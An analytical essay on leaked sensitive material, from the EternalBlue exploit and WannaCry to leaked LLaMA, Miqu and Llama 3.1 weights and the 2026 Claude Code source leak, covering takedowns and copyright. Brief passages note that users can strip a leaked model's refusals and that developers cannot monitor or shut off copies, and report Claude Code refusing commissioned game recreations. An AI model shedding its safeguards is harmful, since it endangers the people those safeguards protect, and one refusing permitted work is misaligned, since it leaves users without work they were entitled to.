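American computers mostly escaped WannaCry, and the *Washington Post* noted that the US military and many other institutions had updated especially vulnerable software since the NSA began using EternalBlue. Critics said the outcome could have been much worse if the Shadow Brokers had published in 2014, before those upgrades, or if Microsoft had not had a patch ready. Any additional damage would have come entirely from the state of the computers, since the leaked files would have been the same.

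The leaked tools remained useful for years because some computers were still unpatched. Between 15 May and mid-September 2017, the NHS found another 92 organisations whose computers were trying to contact WannaCry's kill-switch address. Some may have been running security checks, but others had probably been infected after WannaCry stopped locking files. In December 2017, researchers found criminals using EternalBlue and another leaked exploit to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

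Buckeye apparently disappeared in mid-2017, but someone was still using its tools in September 2018. That month Symantec told Microsoft about the second of the two flaws, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019. Symantec then found a version of the exploit that someone had apparently built eleven days after the fix, evidently still expecting to find unpatched computers.

Patching a flaw also does not erase what people learn from a leak about how a skilled agency builds a tool to exploit it. De Tomas Colatin notes that others adapted one of the first leaked tools, which attacked Cisco equipment, to work on newer versions of the company's software.

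The Shadow Brokers also revealed information that, unlike a software flaw, could not be patched. In April 2017 they publicly identified Jake Williams, a security expert who had written about them, as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit. They were right, and Williams had never disclosed that he had worked there, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

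The same is true of much of the information in the earlier cases. Nobody can change the physics of a hydrogen bomb. A vaccine would partly protect people against a dangerous influenza virus, but it takes months to make and has to reach a large part of the population. For the Afghans on the leaked list, the closest equivalent to a software update was relocation to Britain, which was far slower and more expensive.

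### The dispute over hoarding flaws

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of "stockpiling" software flaws that they could not keep safe. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compares the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Smith wanted an international agreement that would require governments to report flaws to the companies concerned instead of keeping, selling or exploiting them.

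The missile comparison understates the problem because a stolen exploit, unlike a stolen missile, can be copied without limit, and its owner may not notice the theft. But a patch can protect computers against an exploit, a defense with no equivalent for missiles, and Microsoft had one available before WannaCry.

Smith was also defending Microsoft, which had written the faulty software. The company had stopped patching Windows XP years earlier but issued a patch immediately after the attack, which suggests it could have done so sooner. An earlier patch would have helped some hospitals, though most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7.

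Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, answered that reporting every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament" and that it was "nonsense" to think everything would then be fine. WannaCry partly supports his view, because it exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that the government needed some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go unnoticed.

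Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said that the agency reported about 90% of the flaws it found, but EternalBlue was in the other 10%. An agency has most reason to keep the flaws that let it into the largest number of computers, and those flaws would also do the most harm if someone else obtained them. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, acknowledged this conflict and said that the breadth of the possible harm should count heavily in deciding whether to report a flaw.

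A decision to keep a flaw secret should also account for time. If the chance that somebody steals or rediscovers the flaw is 10% a year, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is about 41%. Secrecy could therefore have been reasonable when the NSA first found the flaw and become unreasonable later, even while the tool was still producing good intelligence.

For years the NSA weighed internally whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. In 2014 the White House introduced a process that included other agencies, among them the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. The government did not make the rules public until 15 November 2017, when the Trump administration published a charter for what it calls the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces the White House statement that accompanied the charter. The Washington Times (2017)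 called the charter the government's first public explanation of how it makes these decisions, and linked its release to concern over lost hacking tools.

The charter was an improvement because people could finally argue about the rules. But the government can't publish its decision to keep a particular flaw secret without revealing the flaw, so outsiders still have to trust officials to weigh the risks properly. The stronger argument for Smith's position is that the NSA had five years to report EternalBlue. If it had done so early, many of the computers that WannaCry infected would have received the patch long before 2017, through an ordinary update or a newer version of Windows. Computers that couldn't be updated would still have been exposed, but the attackers would have had far fewer targets.

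## Takedowns of leaked AI model weights

In February 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, offered a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers. A week later someone posted a link that let anyone download it. Meta used copyright notices to remove copies and a popular download script from websites, but the model kept circulating on a file-sharing network with no central host to notify. The companies behind two later leaked models stood to lose less from the leaks, and one did not press for removal. It is still unclear whether a developer owns any copyright in a model's weights, though a German court has found that some weights contain other people's songs.

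### A large file that works without its maker

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and converts the result back into text. The program that does this is fairly short, and Meta had published its program for LLaMA. Anyone with the weights could therefore run the model on their own machine, and Meta could not see their questions or refuse to answer them.

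The size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how precisely the computer stores each one:

File size in gigabytes = *N* × *b* / 8

where *N* is the number of weights in billions and *b* is the number of bits used for each. Developers often release weights at 16 bits. Users can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat worse but much easier to run.

| Model | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
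|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 810 GB | 202.5 GB |

Training the largest LLaMA model took Meta about a million hours of processor time, which would cost around $2 million at $2 an hour. Copying the model over a 100-megabit connection takes about three hours.

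Running LLaMA was harder. It had not been trained for conversation, and Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge for its article *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* that most people did not own the hardware for the largest version. But users quickly found ways to run LLaMA on less hardware. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one user ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit weights would not have fitted, so the user had presumably rounded them to lower precision. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

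### A week of controlled access

Meta began taking applications for access to LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It considered researchers case by case and required them to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. The US biosecurity board had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers, with full details available only to approved readers. On 3 March, seven days after applications opened, a link to the complete set of LLaMA files appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

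The link was a torrent, which divides a file into pieces that each downloader also supplies to others. No single company stores the file, so an owner cannot remove it by sending someone a notice. Meta could have tried to trace the participants through their internet addresses and pursue them individually, as record companies had done with people who shared music. But many would have been abroad, and stopping one would still have left the others with complete copies.

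Users also uploaded the weights to ordinary websites, including GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted one of the notices and warned people not to upload the weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* attributed that notice to GitHub, but given Delangue's position, it may have come from Hugging Face.

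Meta would not tell The Verge whether the leaked LLaMA files were genuine. Its takedown requests more or less confirmed that they were, but this revealed little, because an engineer named Matthew Di Ferrante had already compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Anyone with approved access to LLaMA could make the same check, whereas readers could not verify for themselves what they learned from the *Progressive* affidavits.

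### The GitHub notice

On 20 March a contractor, OpSec Online, sent GitHub a takedown notice on Meta's behalf, which GitHub archived as Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). OpSec Online claimed that Meta owned LLaMA and that GitHub was hosting infringing material, or helping people download it, at llama-dl. Llama-dl was a short script that fetched the weights from another server. Its author, Shawn Presser (shawwn), said he had downloaded the model from Facebook, not 4chan.

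Other users had made hundreds of copies of the script. The contractor said it had reviewed a "representative number" of them and believed that all or most infringed to the same extent. GitHub has a procedure for such claims when a project and its copies total more than a hundred, and it acted against the whole network of 403 repositories. If the copies had been on separate websites, Meta would have needed to find each one and write to its host.

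The procedure efficiently removed the download script, but the weights remained available. Anyone who had already saved the script could still run it for as long as the other server supplied the files, and the torrent was unaffected. US law allows takedown notices against links to infringing material, so the absence of weights in the script did not by itself make Meta's complaint unreasonable. However, the complaint depended on the weights being protected by copyright.

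The notice had more effect on people who wanted to obey the law. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms. At Stanford University, researchers who had adapted LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca held back their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The makers of another adaptation, Vicuna, initially published only the difference between their weights and Meta's:

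Vicuna's weights = LLaMA's weights + published difference

To run Vicuna, a user had to obtain LLaMA's weights separately and add Vicuna's published weight differences to them. In principle this kept Vicuna within Meta's licence, but anyone who had downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights by torrent could do the same.

### The senators' letter and Meta's open releases

A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company's original strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would keep sharing its research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

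On 6 June Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak regrettable but predictable and said Meta's protections seemed minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered alternatives, such as letting researchers use the model through systems it controlled.

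That would have given Meta far more control than sending notices after the leak, because it could have cut off anyone who misused the model. But it would also have prevented some of the research Meta wanted to encourage. The senators acknowledged that some kinds of testing are easier with access to the full model than on a closed system.

Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, which anyone who accepted the licence could download and most businesses could use. The leak may have contributed to this decision by showing how much outside programmers would improve a model without being paid. But Meta was already moving towards openness. It had shared earlier models with researchers and had described LLaMA as a step towards "democratizing access", and the senators noted in their letter that its chief AI scientist considered open models important to its commercial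 success. Nothing Meta has said publicly shows that it would have kept Llama 2 closed without the leak.

### NovelAI, Miqu and Llama 3.1

An earlier leak did more direct damage to its owner's business. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sold access to tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. It had launched its image generator only days before. The source code and image model soon circulated as a torrent, so people could get the main product without a subscription. Hobbyists blended the leaked weights with those of other models and shared the results, often without saying where they came from. NovelAI kept its customers by running a convenient service and training newer models.

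Mistral, a French AI company, reacted more mildly to a leak. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral sold. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. He did not press for its removal, and jokingly suggested on the Hugging Face page that the user might credit Mistral.

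Mensch had good reasons to respond this way. The leaked copy was a lower-precision version of an old model, and he used the occasion to say that the company had made progress since. He also said that the copy was watermarked, which may have helped Mistral identify the customer. A fight over removal would have annoyed the developers Mistral hoped to sell to. Mistral's legal position was also complicated, since it had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Confirming the leak told users that Miqu was genuine, but they had largely worked that out already.

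Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, appeared as a torrent on 22 July 2024, the day before Meta planned to release it. Meta lost little except some control over the announcement. Even a successful takedown would have kept the model from the public for only about a day.

The Claude Code leak of 2026 exposed a program's source code, not a model's weights. One report from that year does concern weights, though Meta had released the original models itself. According to an unconfirmed summary of a Reddit post, Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the Heretic Free Software Project removed all its altered versions of Llama after receiving a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. If the account is accurate, Meta could still get a project with a known organiser to remove the altered models, but anyone who had already downloaded them would still have copies.

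### Whether a developer owns its weights

Takedown notices allege copyright infringement, but it is doubtful that copyright protects weights. US courts do not appear to have ruled on the question. US copyright requires a human author and some creativity, and does not cover methods, facts or purely functional things. A computer automatically adjusted the 65 billion numbers in LLaMA to make the model better at predicting text, and nobody at Meta chose any of them.

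A developer could reply that a camera also works automatically, yet the law protects photographs because the photographer chooses the subject, angle and light. Meta's engineers similarly chose the training data, the model's structure and the training method. This argument is reasonable, but the comparison is not very close, because a photographer's choices are visible in the picture, while the engineers' choices mostly affect how well the model works, which copyright is not meant to protect. British law may be more generous to developers, because its 1988 copyright act treats the person who arranges for a computer to generate a work as the author.

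Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarised a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its model while arguing against copyright claims by others. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can own something it made by lawfully using other people's work. But a developer will find it harder to claim its weights as creative expression if it also insists that they are only statistical facts about language.

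These doubts made little practical difference in 2023 because no judge had to consider them. OpSec swore under penalty of perjury only that it was authorised to act for the owner. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* says that keeping its safe harbor is important to the company. A user who sent a counter-notice would have risked a lawsuit from Meta.

Hosts may now be more willing to resist takedown requests. GitHub reported removing a record 47,228 projects in response to copyright notices in 2025. But TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* notes that GitHub also highlighted *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court ruling that gives platforms more room to side with developers against copyright owners. It would be natural for hosts to use the ruling when a claim to own model weights is disputed.

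Trade secret law suits weights that are still secret better than copyright does, because it doesn't require them to be creative works. It would have helped NovelAI against the person who broke in. But its protection weakens as copies spread, as the film industry found in California when it tried to suppress DeCSS. Contracts are similarly limited, since Mistral could hold its customer to an agreement but not the thousands of strangers who downloaded Miqu.

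### Photographs and songs inside the weights

Other people may have a stronger copyright claim over a model's weights than its developer does. If a model has memorised a song well enough to reproduce it, the songwriter can argue that the weights contain a copy. Courts in England and Germany have reached different conclusions on this question, although they considered different models and evidence.

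The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that Stability AI had trained partly on photographs from the agency Getty Images. The training had probably taken place in the United States, so Getty relied on a British rule against importing an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. It accepted that an electronic file could count as an imported article, but held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. As Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains, it made no difference that training had involved copying the photographs.

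Getty received permission to appeal in December. Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette that the judge who granted it said the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* confirms that the dispute went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

If Getty won there, the law would probably cover the downloadable copies of Stable Diffusion, which nobody can recall, but not the hosted model, which Stability could switch off. The High Court had found that downloading the weights in Britain amounted to importing them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. People who used the model through a website were using weights on servers abroad, which Taylor Wessing (2026) thought would presumably not infringe.

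GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, brought the German cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine popular songs in a form they could reproduce. The court established this by comparing the original lyrics with the chatbot's output, according to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that an appeal was pending in August 2026.

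On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Munich Regional Court I (2026) describes GEMA's test on six songs, among them "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody. They repeated the request between 4 and 176 times per song and gave the court one result for each. Selecting one result from 176 could have made a rare coincidence look like memorisation. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing music and that it had chosen the clearest examples.

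The court held that the model had memorised the songs and that storing them was a form of copying. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court found that Germany's exception for copying works in order to analyse them did not apply. According to the blog post *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, the judges also noted that not every model memorises its training data. The decision is therefore compatible with the English one, because a model can learn from a photograph without keeping a usable copy of it, even if another model keeps a recognisable song.

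### Orders to delete a model

German law allows a copyright owner to demand the destruction of unlawful copies that an infringer owns or possesses, unless disproportionate. A finding that model weights contain songs could therefore support an order to delete the weights. The orders against Suno in the official German text, LG München I (2026), forbid it to store the six songs as model parameters in Germany or to offer them there through its service, but do not require Suno to delete the weights. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. The judgment was not yet final, CMS noted, but GEMA could provisionally enforce each ban by putting up €150,000 as security.

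The ban on storage could be nearly as disruptive as deletion. Nobody has a reliable way to remove six songs from a trained model without affecting the rest. A filter might stop Suno's model from playing the songs to users, but GEMA had argued that filters don't remove the copy in the weights. Suno would probably have to retrain the two model versions, replace them, obtain a licence, or stop storing and offering them in Germany.

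An order like this can work because Suno runs a hosted model and knows where its copies are. The same was true of the photo app Everalbum in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made it delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. A similar order over LLaMA could have bound Meta and a few websites. If a leaked model contained songs by GEMA's members, GEMA would have a much clearer claim to own the songs than Meta had to own LLaMA. It could ask Hugging Face to remove the model, but it would have no way to remove copies shared by torrent.

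### Predicted harm and traced harm

When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who warned that each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability that its makers had missed. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought that Meta was in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious person who looked for it.

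Others doubted the forecasts. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet there seemed to be no documented cases, not counting students who cheated or websites that published careless AI-written articles.

Early examples of misuse were minor, and some did not depend on the leak. The senators mentioned that people had used LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and that Stanford had taken down its Alpaca chatbot because it gave false and troubling answers. A programmer on 4chan built a chatbot from LLaMA that users prompted into hate speech, but he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. His case is therefore better evidence of poor vetting by Meta than of what a successful takedown would have prevented.

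In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described a chatbot they had built on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta's terms did not allow this use, but the chatbot was experimental, and there is no public evidence that it depended on a leaked copy. No major fraud, cyberattack or other serious crime has been publicly traced to the LLaMA leak.

The lack of known harm from the LLaMA leak is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. LLaMA could have contributed to many small frauds without anyone knowing, because a phishing email isn't labeled with the model that wrote it, and a criminal who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer.

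But criminals also had other options. The senators themselves said that people had already used ChatGPT, a hosted model with safeguards, for phishing and fraud. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals in mid-2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, a model that EleutherAI had released openly two years earlier. Llama 2 became available 137 days after the torrent appeared. Even if Meta had recovered every copy of LLaMA in March, it would have kept models of that quality from the public for about four and a half months at most, unless it had changed its plans for Llama 2.

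## The Claude Code source leak of 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. The leak included no model weights. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories after receiving a copyright notice from Anthropic, which then cut its request to one repository and 96 copies of it. Meanwhile, a developer had used a rival company's AI to rewrite the core of the program in another language. Anthropic's notice did not cover that version, and a month later its legality was still untested.

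### A debugging file

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, but a Claude model on a remote server decides what to do. Programmers call the software that connects the two a harness. It gathers the information the model needs, provides instructions for using other programs and sets some limits on the model's behaviour. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) noted that some of the product's abilities come from the harness, so competitors could learn from it. But the leaked code was less self-sufficient than LLaMA's weights, because anyone who wanted to run it still needed a model, and Anthropic could refuse to supply one.

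Anthropic normally distributes Claude Code in a compressed, hard-to-read form. A source map is a debugging file that links this form to the original code. Trend Micro explained that Anthropic's build software produces source maps by default, and that the release settings did not exclude them. Anthropic therefore published version 2.1.88 to npm, a public registry of software packages, with a source map of about 60 megabytes. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map contained a link to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's own cloud storage.

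### From the first post to the retraction

The researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the leaked file on Tuesday morning. A post on X with a link to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Within hours, people had copied the code to GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the package and confirmed the leak the same day, blaming human error and saying no sensitive customer data had been exposed.

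GitHub received Anthropic's notice late on Tuesday, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, an extract from Ars Technica. By Wednesday, GitHub had disabled the repository where a user called nirholas had posted the code, and everything linked to it. Programmers who had never shared the code complained that they had lost their projects too. Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removal to the addresses listed in the notice, and Bloomberg described the removal that day as significantly scaled back. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote that the wider removal "was not intentional".

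Published accounts disagree about what GitHub removed. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) counts 8,100 notices, but that was the number of repositories GitHub disabled. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations", which is also misleading because some of the repositories held no leaked code. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, an extract from PCMag, gives the final scope as one repository and 96 copies, about 1.2% of the original total. Some of the other 8,000 or so repositories probably did contain the leaked code, since people kept copying it while Anthropic's lawyers prepared their list.

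Even the first removal may have missed most of the copies. Root.cz's Czech report *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků* said users had copied one leaked repository more than 41,500 times. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* added that people had stored the code on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices.

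### How one notice reached the wrong repositories

A fork is a user's own copy of a GitHub repository, and it stays linked to the original and its other forks in a network. Anthropic had a public Claude Code repository that programmers could fork. The leaked code was evidently in the same network, so a notice against the whole network also covered copies of material that Anthropic had chosen to publish. PiunikaWeb (2026) described one disabled fork that contained only documentation, examples and "skills", which are sets of instructions for the tool. Another belonged to a developer who had only proposed an edit to a skill.

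GitHub used to disable every fork along with its parent. According to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, it stopped because forks can differ significantly from the original, and it told copyright owners to investigate and name each fork. But it kept an exception for large networks, and Meta's contractor used that exception in 2023. Anthropic named 96 forks but also swore, as the contractor had, that "all or most" of the network infringed.

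In a network of 8,100 repositories, the claim that most infringe would be true if 4,051 did, and GitHub could then disable 4,049 lawful projects. The choice of sample also matters. A lawyer who looked only at recent forks of the leaked code would find it in nearly all of them but learn nothing about older forks elsewhere in the network.

The owners also got no warning. When a notice identifies particular files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them. Anthropic's lawyer had claimed that the entire repository infringed, and GitHub disables a repository without waiting in that case.

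US law makes the sender of a takedown notice liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes copyright, but not for an honest mistake. The technology writer Gergely Orosz therefore overstated the case when he said it was not legal to send a notice for something that breaks no copyright. A fairer criticism is that Anthropic should have foreseen the problem. It had accidentally exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, and the notice it sent that March led GitHub to disable a network of 438 repositories under the same exception (GitHub, 2025).

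Takedown notices generally create poor incentives. The sender saves time by making a broad claim, the host is safest if it complies, and mistakes harm users. In 2025 GitHub disabled about 18 repositories for every notice it processed. Jenkins mentions that developers have suggested making senders pay a refundable deposit. This would make companies more careful, but it would also burden a lone programmer whose work a company had copied.

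### An overnight rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and very heavy user of Claude Code, expected Anthropic to act against copies of the leaked code. Jin used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python and published the result as Claw-Code. About 100,000 people bookmarked it within a day, reportedly making it the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history.

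Some reports, including one relayed in Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, say that Jin was responding to the takedowns. But *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dykema, says the rewrite appeared before GitHub could process the notices. This order of events fits better with a notice that arrived late on Tuesday.

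According to Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore*, Claw-Code reproduced the program's "structural skeleton", including how it handles commands, tools and sessions, but not the whole program. It was still written remarkably quickly. A programmer writing 100 lines a day would need about 20 years to rewrite 512,000 lines. People have long been able to imitate a program without copying its code, but it used to take so long that the owner could release something better first.

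### Whether the rewrite infringes

Copyright protects expression rather than ideas, so anyone may write a program that asks for permission before deleting a file, although the particular code that does this may be protected. Rewriting that code in another programming language is not enough to avoid infringement, because the copyright owner also controls translations and other adaptations. Similarly, a translator needs permission to translate an English novel into French, even though the two versions may not share a single sentence.

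Claw-Code would therefore infringe if it copied protected expression, which can sometimes include a program's structure, but not if it reproduced only ideas and functions. The traditional way to stay within the law is a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, then writes a new program from the description.

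Jin described the project as a "clean-room Python rewrite", according to Bean, Kinney & Korman's *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*. The label is doubtful because nothing suggests that a second team worked without access to the leaked code. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* asks whether separate AI agents could fill the two teams' roles if their instructions kept one of them away from the source. This seems possible with complete records of what each agent had read, but the original code might also have been in a model's training data.

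Another dispute that March showed how much programmers disagreed on this question. The maintainers of chardet, an open-source program, had used AI to rewrite it and claimed that its original licence no longer applied. In an exchange reproduced by Willison, a critic said that calling the result a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers knew the old code so well. One maintainer admitted that he had worked on it for more than a decade, but replied that a clean room was "a means to an end" and that what mattered was whether the new code derived from the old. He was right that the law does not require a clean room, but independence is hard to prove without one because a court can infer copying from access and close similarity.

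Claw-Code's makers say that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. But a translation of Anthropic's code could pass such an audit, since it need not contain any of the original text. The project's disclaimer says that the repository is "now" centred on Python rather than on the exposed snapshot, which suggests that it once held the leaked code. Jenkins pointed out that the makers' claim remains untested without a direct comparison of the two programs.

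Even if Claw-Code copied protected expression, its makers could argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission. US courts have allowed companies to copy code to learn how to make compatible products. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of a programming interface so that developers could apply familiar skills in a new setting. Dykema thought the defence would be weak here because people had copied unpublished code to make a substitute for the original. That reasoning is convincing for the complete copies on GitHub but less certain for a partial rewrite that its makers gave away, although a free substitute can also take customers from Anthropic.

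### Code that an AI wrote

Anthropic's copyright claim has another weakness, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Copyright Office also refuses protection when an AI system determines the traditional elements of authorship.

Anthropic's engineers may have chosen between versions, revised them and decided how to fit the parts together, and Dykema argued that copyright could cover those contributions. So 90% of the program isn't necessarily free for anyone to copy. The percentage is a poor measure of how much the engineers did, because an engineer might specify a function in detail and correct the result, or might accept whatever Claude produced.

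This doubt matters more for the rewrite than for the copies. Anyone who copies the whole program also copies whatever people contributed to it, so Anthropic had a reasonable basis for its claim against the 97 repositories. Claw-Code took mainly the architecture. The engineers probably had the most influence on that part, but it is also the part most like a method, which copyright doesn't protect. Anthropic could therefore have a good claim against the copies and none against the rewrite. Claw-Code's makers may also have trouble claiming copyright in their program, because Codex wrote so much of it.

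Reed Smith noted that trade secret and patent claims are separate from copyright. A trade secret claim would be difficult because Anthropic had accidentally put the code on a public registry. On 30 April, Jenkins reported that Claw-Code was still online.

### Competitors and malware

The clearest known harm was to people who went looking for the code. By 3 April criminals were distributing malware disguised as the leak, according to the OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. The malware included Vidar, which steals passwords, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through a victim's computer. PiunikaWeb also reported suspicious npm packages aimed at developers who tried to build the program. A build often downloads other packages automatically, so an attacker who publishes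 one under a name the program expects can get into the developer's machine.

The takedowns may have made this slightly worse by removing well-known copies and sending people to unfamiliar ones. But criminals would probably have exploited such a popular search in any case.

The commercial damage is harder to judge, because no public estimate separates any lost sales from the product's rapid growth. The code revealed dozens of unreleased features, including Kairos, an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Competitors could study how Anthropic organised the tool's memory and what it planned to sell next. But outsiders had already worked out how parts of Claude Code operated, and Cherny said that most of the company's experiments never reach customers. The security company Tanium warned that attackers could learn how the tool handles files and enforces its limits.

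### The charge of inconsistency

Anthropic had an obvious reason to send takedown notices. By February, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, and other people were distributing its complete source without permission. The notices could make the original code harder to find and warn established companies not to use it, although competitors who had already read it would still know what it contained.

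Like Meta before it, Anthropic relied on copyright even though the AI industry defends training on other people's work as fair use. Critics saw this as hypocrisy, a charge that appeared in the headline of TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'*. Cory Doctorow's *It's extremely good that Claude's source-code leaked* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026) called the notices a form of "copyright-based censorship". Some programmers responded with mockery and more copies, much as Digg's users had in 2007.

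Dykema replied that the two positions are formally consistent, because a company can believe that training is fair use and that copying an unpublished program to make a competing product is not. This is correct, but a commenter on Slashdot (2026) raised a stronger objection. If code keeps its original restrictions when an AI rewrites it, then code generated by models trained on other people's programs might carry restrictions too.

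Anthropic could answer that training a model on millions of programs is different from giving it a single program and telling it to reproduce it. The distinction is reasonable, but by suing Jin, the company would invite a judge to decide exactly where the line is. This may be one reason it left the rewrite alone, though it has not said so.

heise online's *Claude Code Leak* concluded that companies can probably no longer protect their software just by keeping the source code secret. That goes too far, because Jin could work so quickly only after Anthropic had published the code. AI companies can also restrict what their hosted tools will copy. By November 2026 developers were complaining that Claude Code refused to recreate existing games, even for commissioned work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*. Such a rule would not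 have stopped Jin, who used a competitor's tool.

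## What a developer still controls after its weights leak

After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic could still refuse to supply the model that the program needs. A developer whose model weights leak loses that power. It can't update, monitor or switch off the copies, and users can remove the safeguards it trained into them. It can still build better models and ask hosting companies to refuse to host the leaked one. According to an estimate from May 2026, a leading model that leaked on its release date would stay ahead of freely available models for about four months, but its dangerous abilities would last as long as the copies did.

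### A frozen snapshot and a permanent floor

A leaked model can be seen as a snapshot of what the company could do on the day it finished training it. The company still has the data, staff and computers it used. It doesn't fix the copy's faults or add newer knowledge to it, and customers soon have something better to buy. Mistral's chief executive took roughly this view of the Miqu leak.

Others see the leaked model as a permanent minimum for what anyone can do. Users can raise that minimum after the leak without the developer's help. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They can connect it to a search engine, so that it can look up events that happened after its training ended, or to programs that let it act on a computer. They can also remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

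Both descriptions are accurate, but the snapshot view describes how much better the leaked model is than the models people can already download, while the floor view describes what someone can do with the leaked model. A model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's network doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out. The attack might become harder in the meantime, but that depends on the hospital improving its security.

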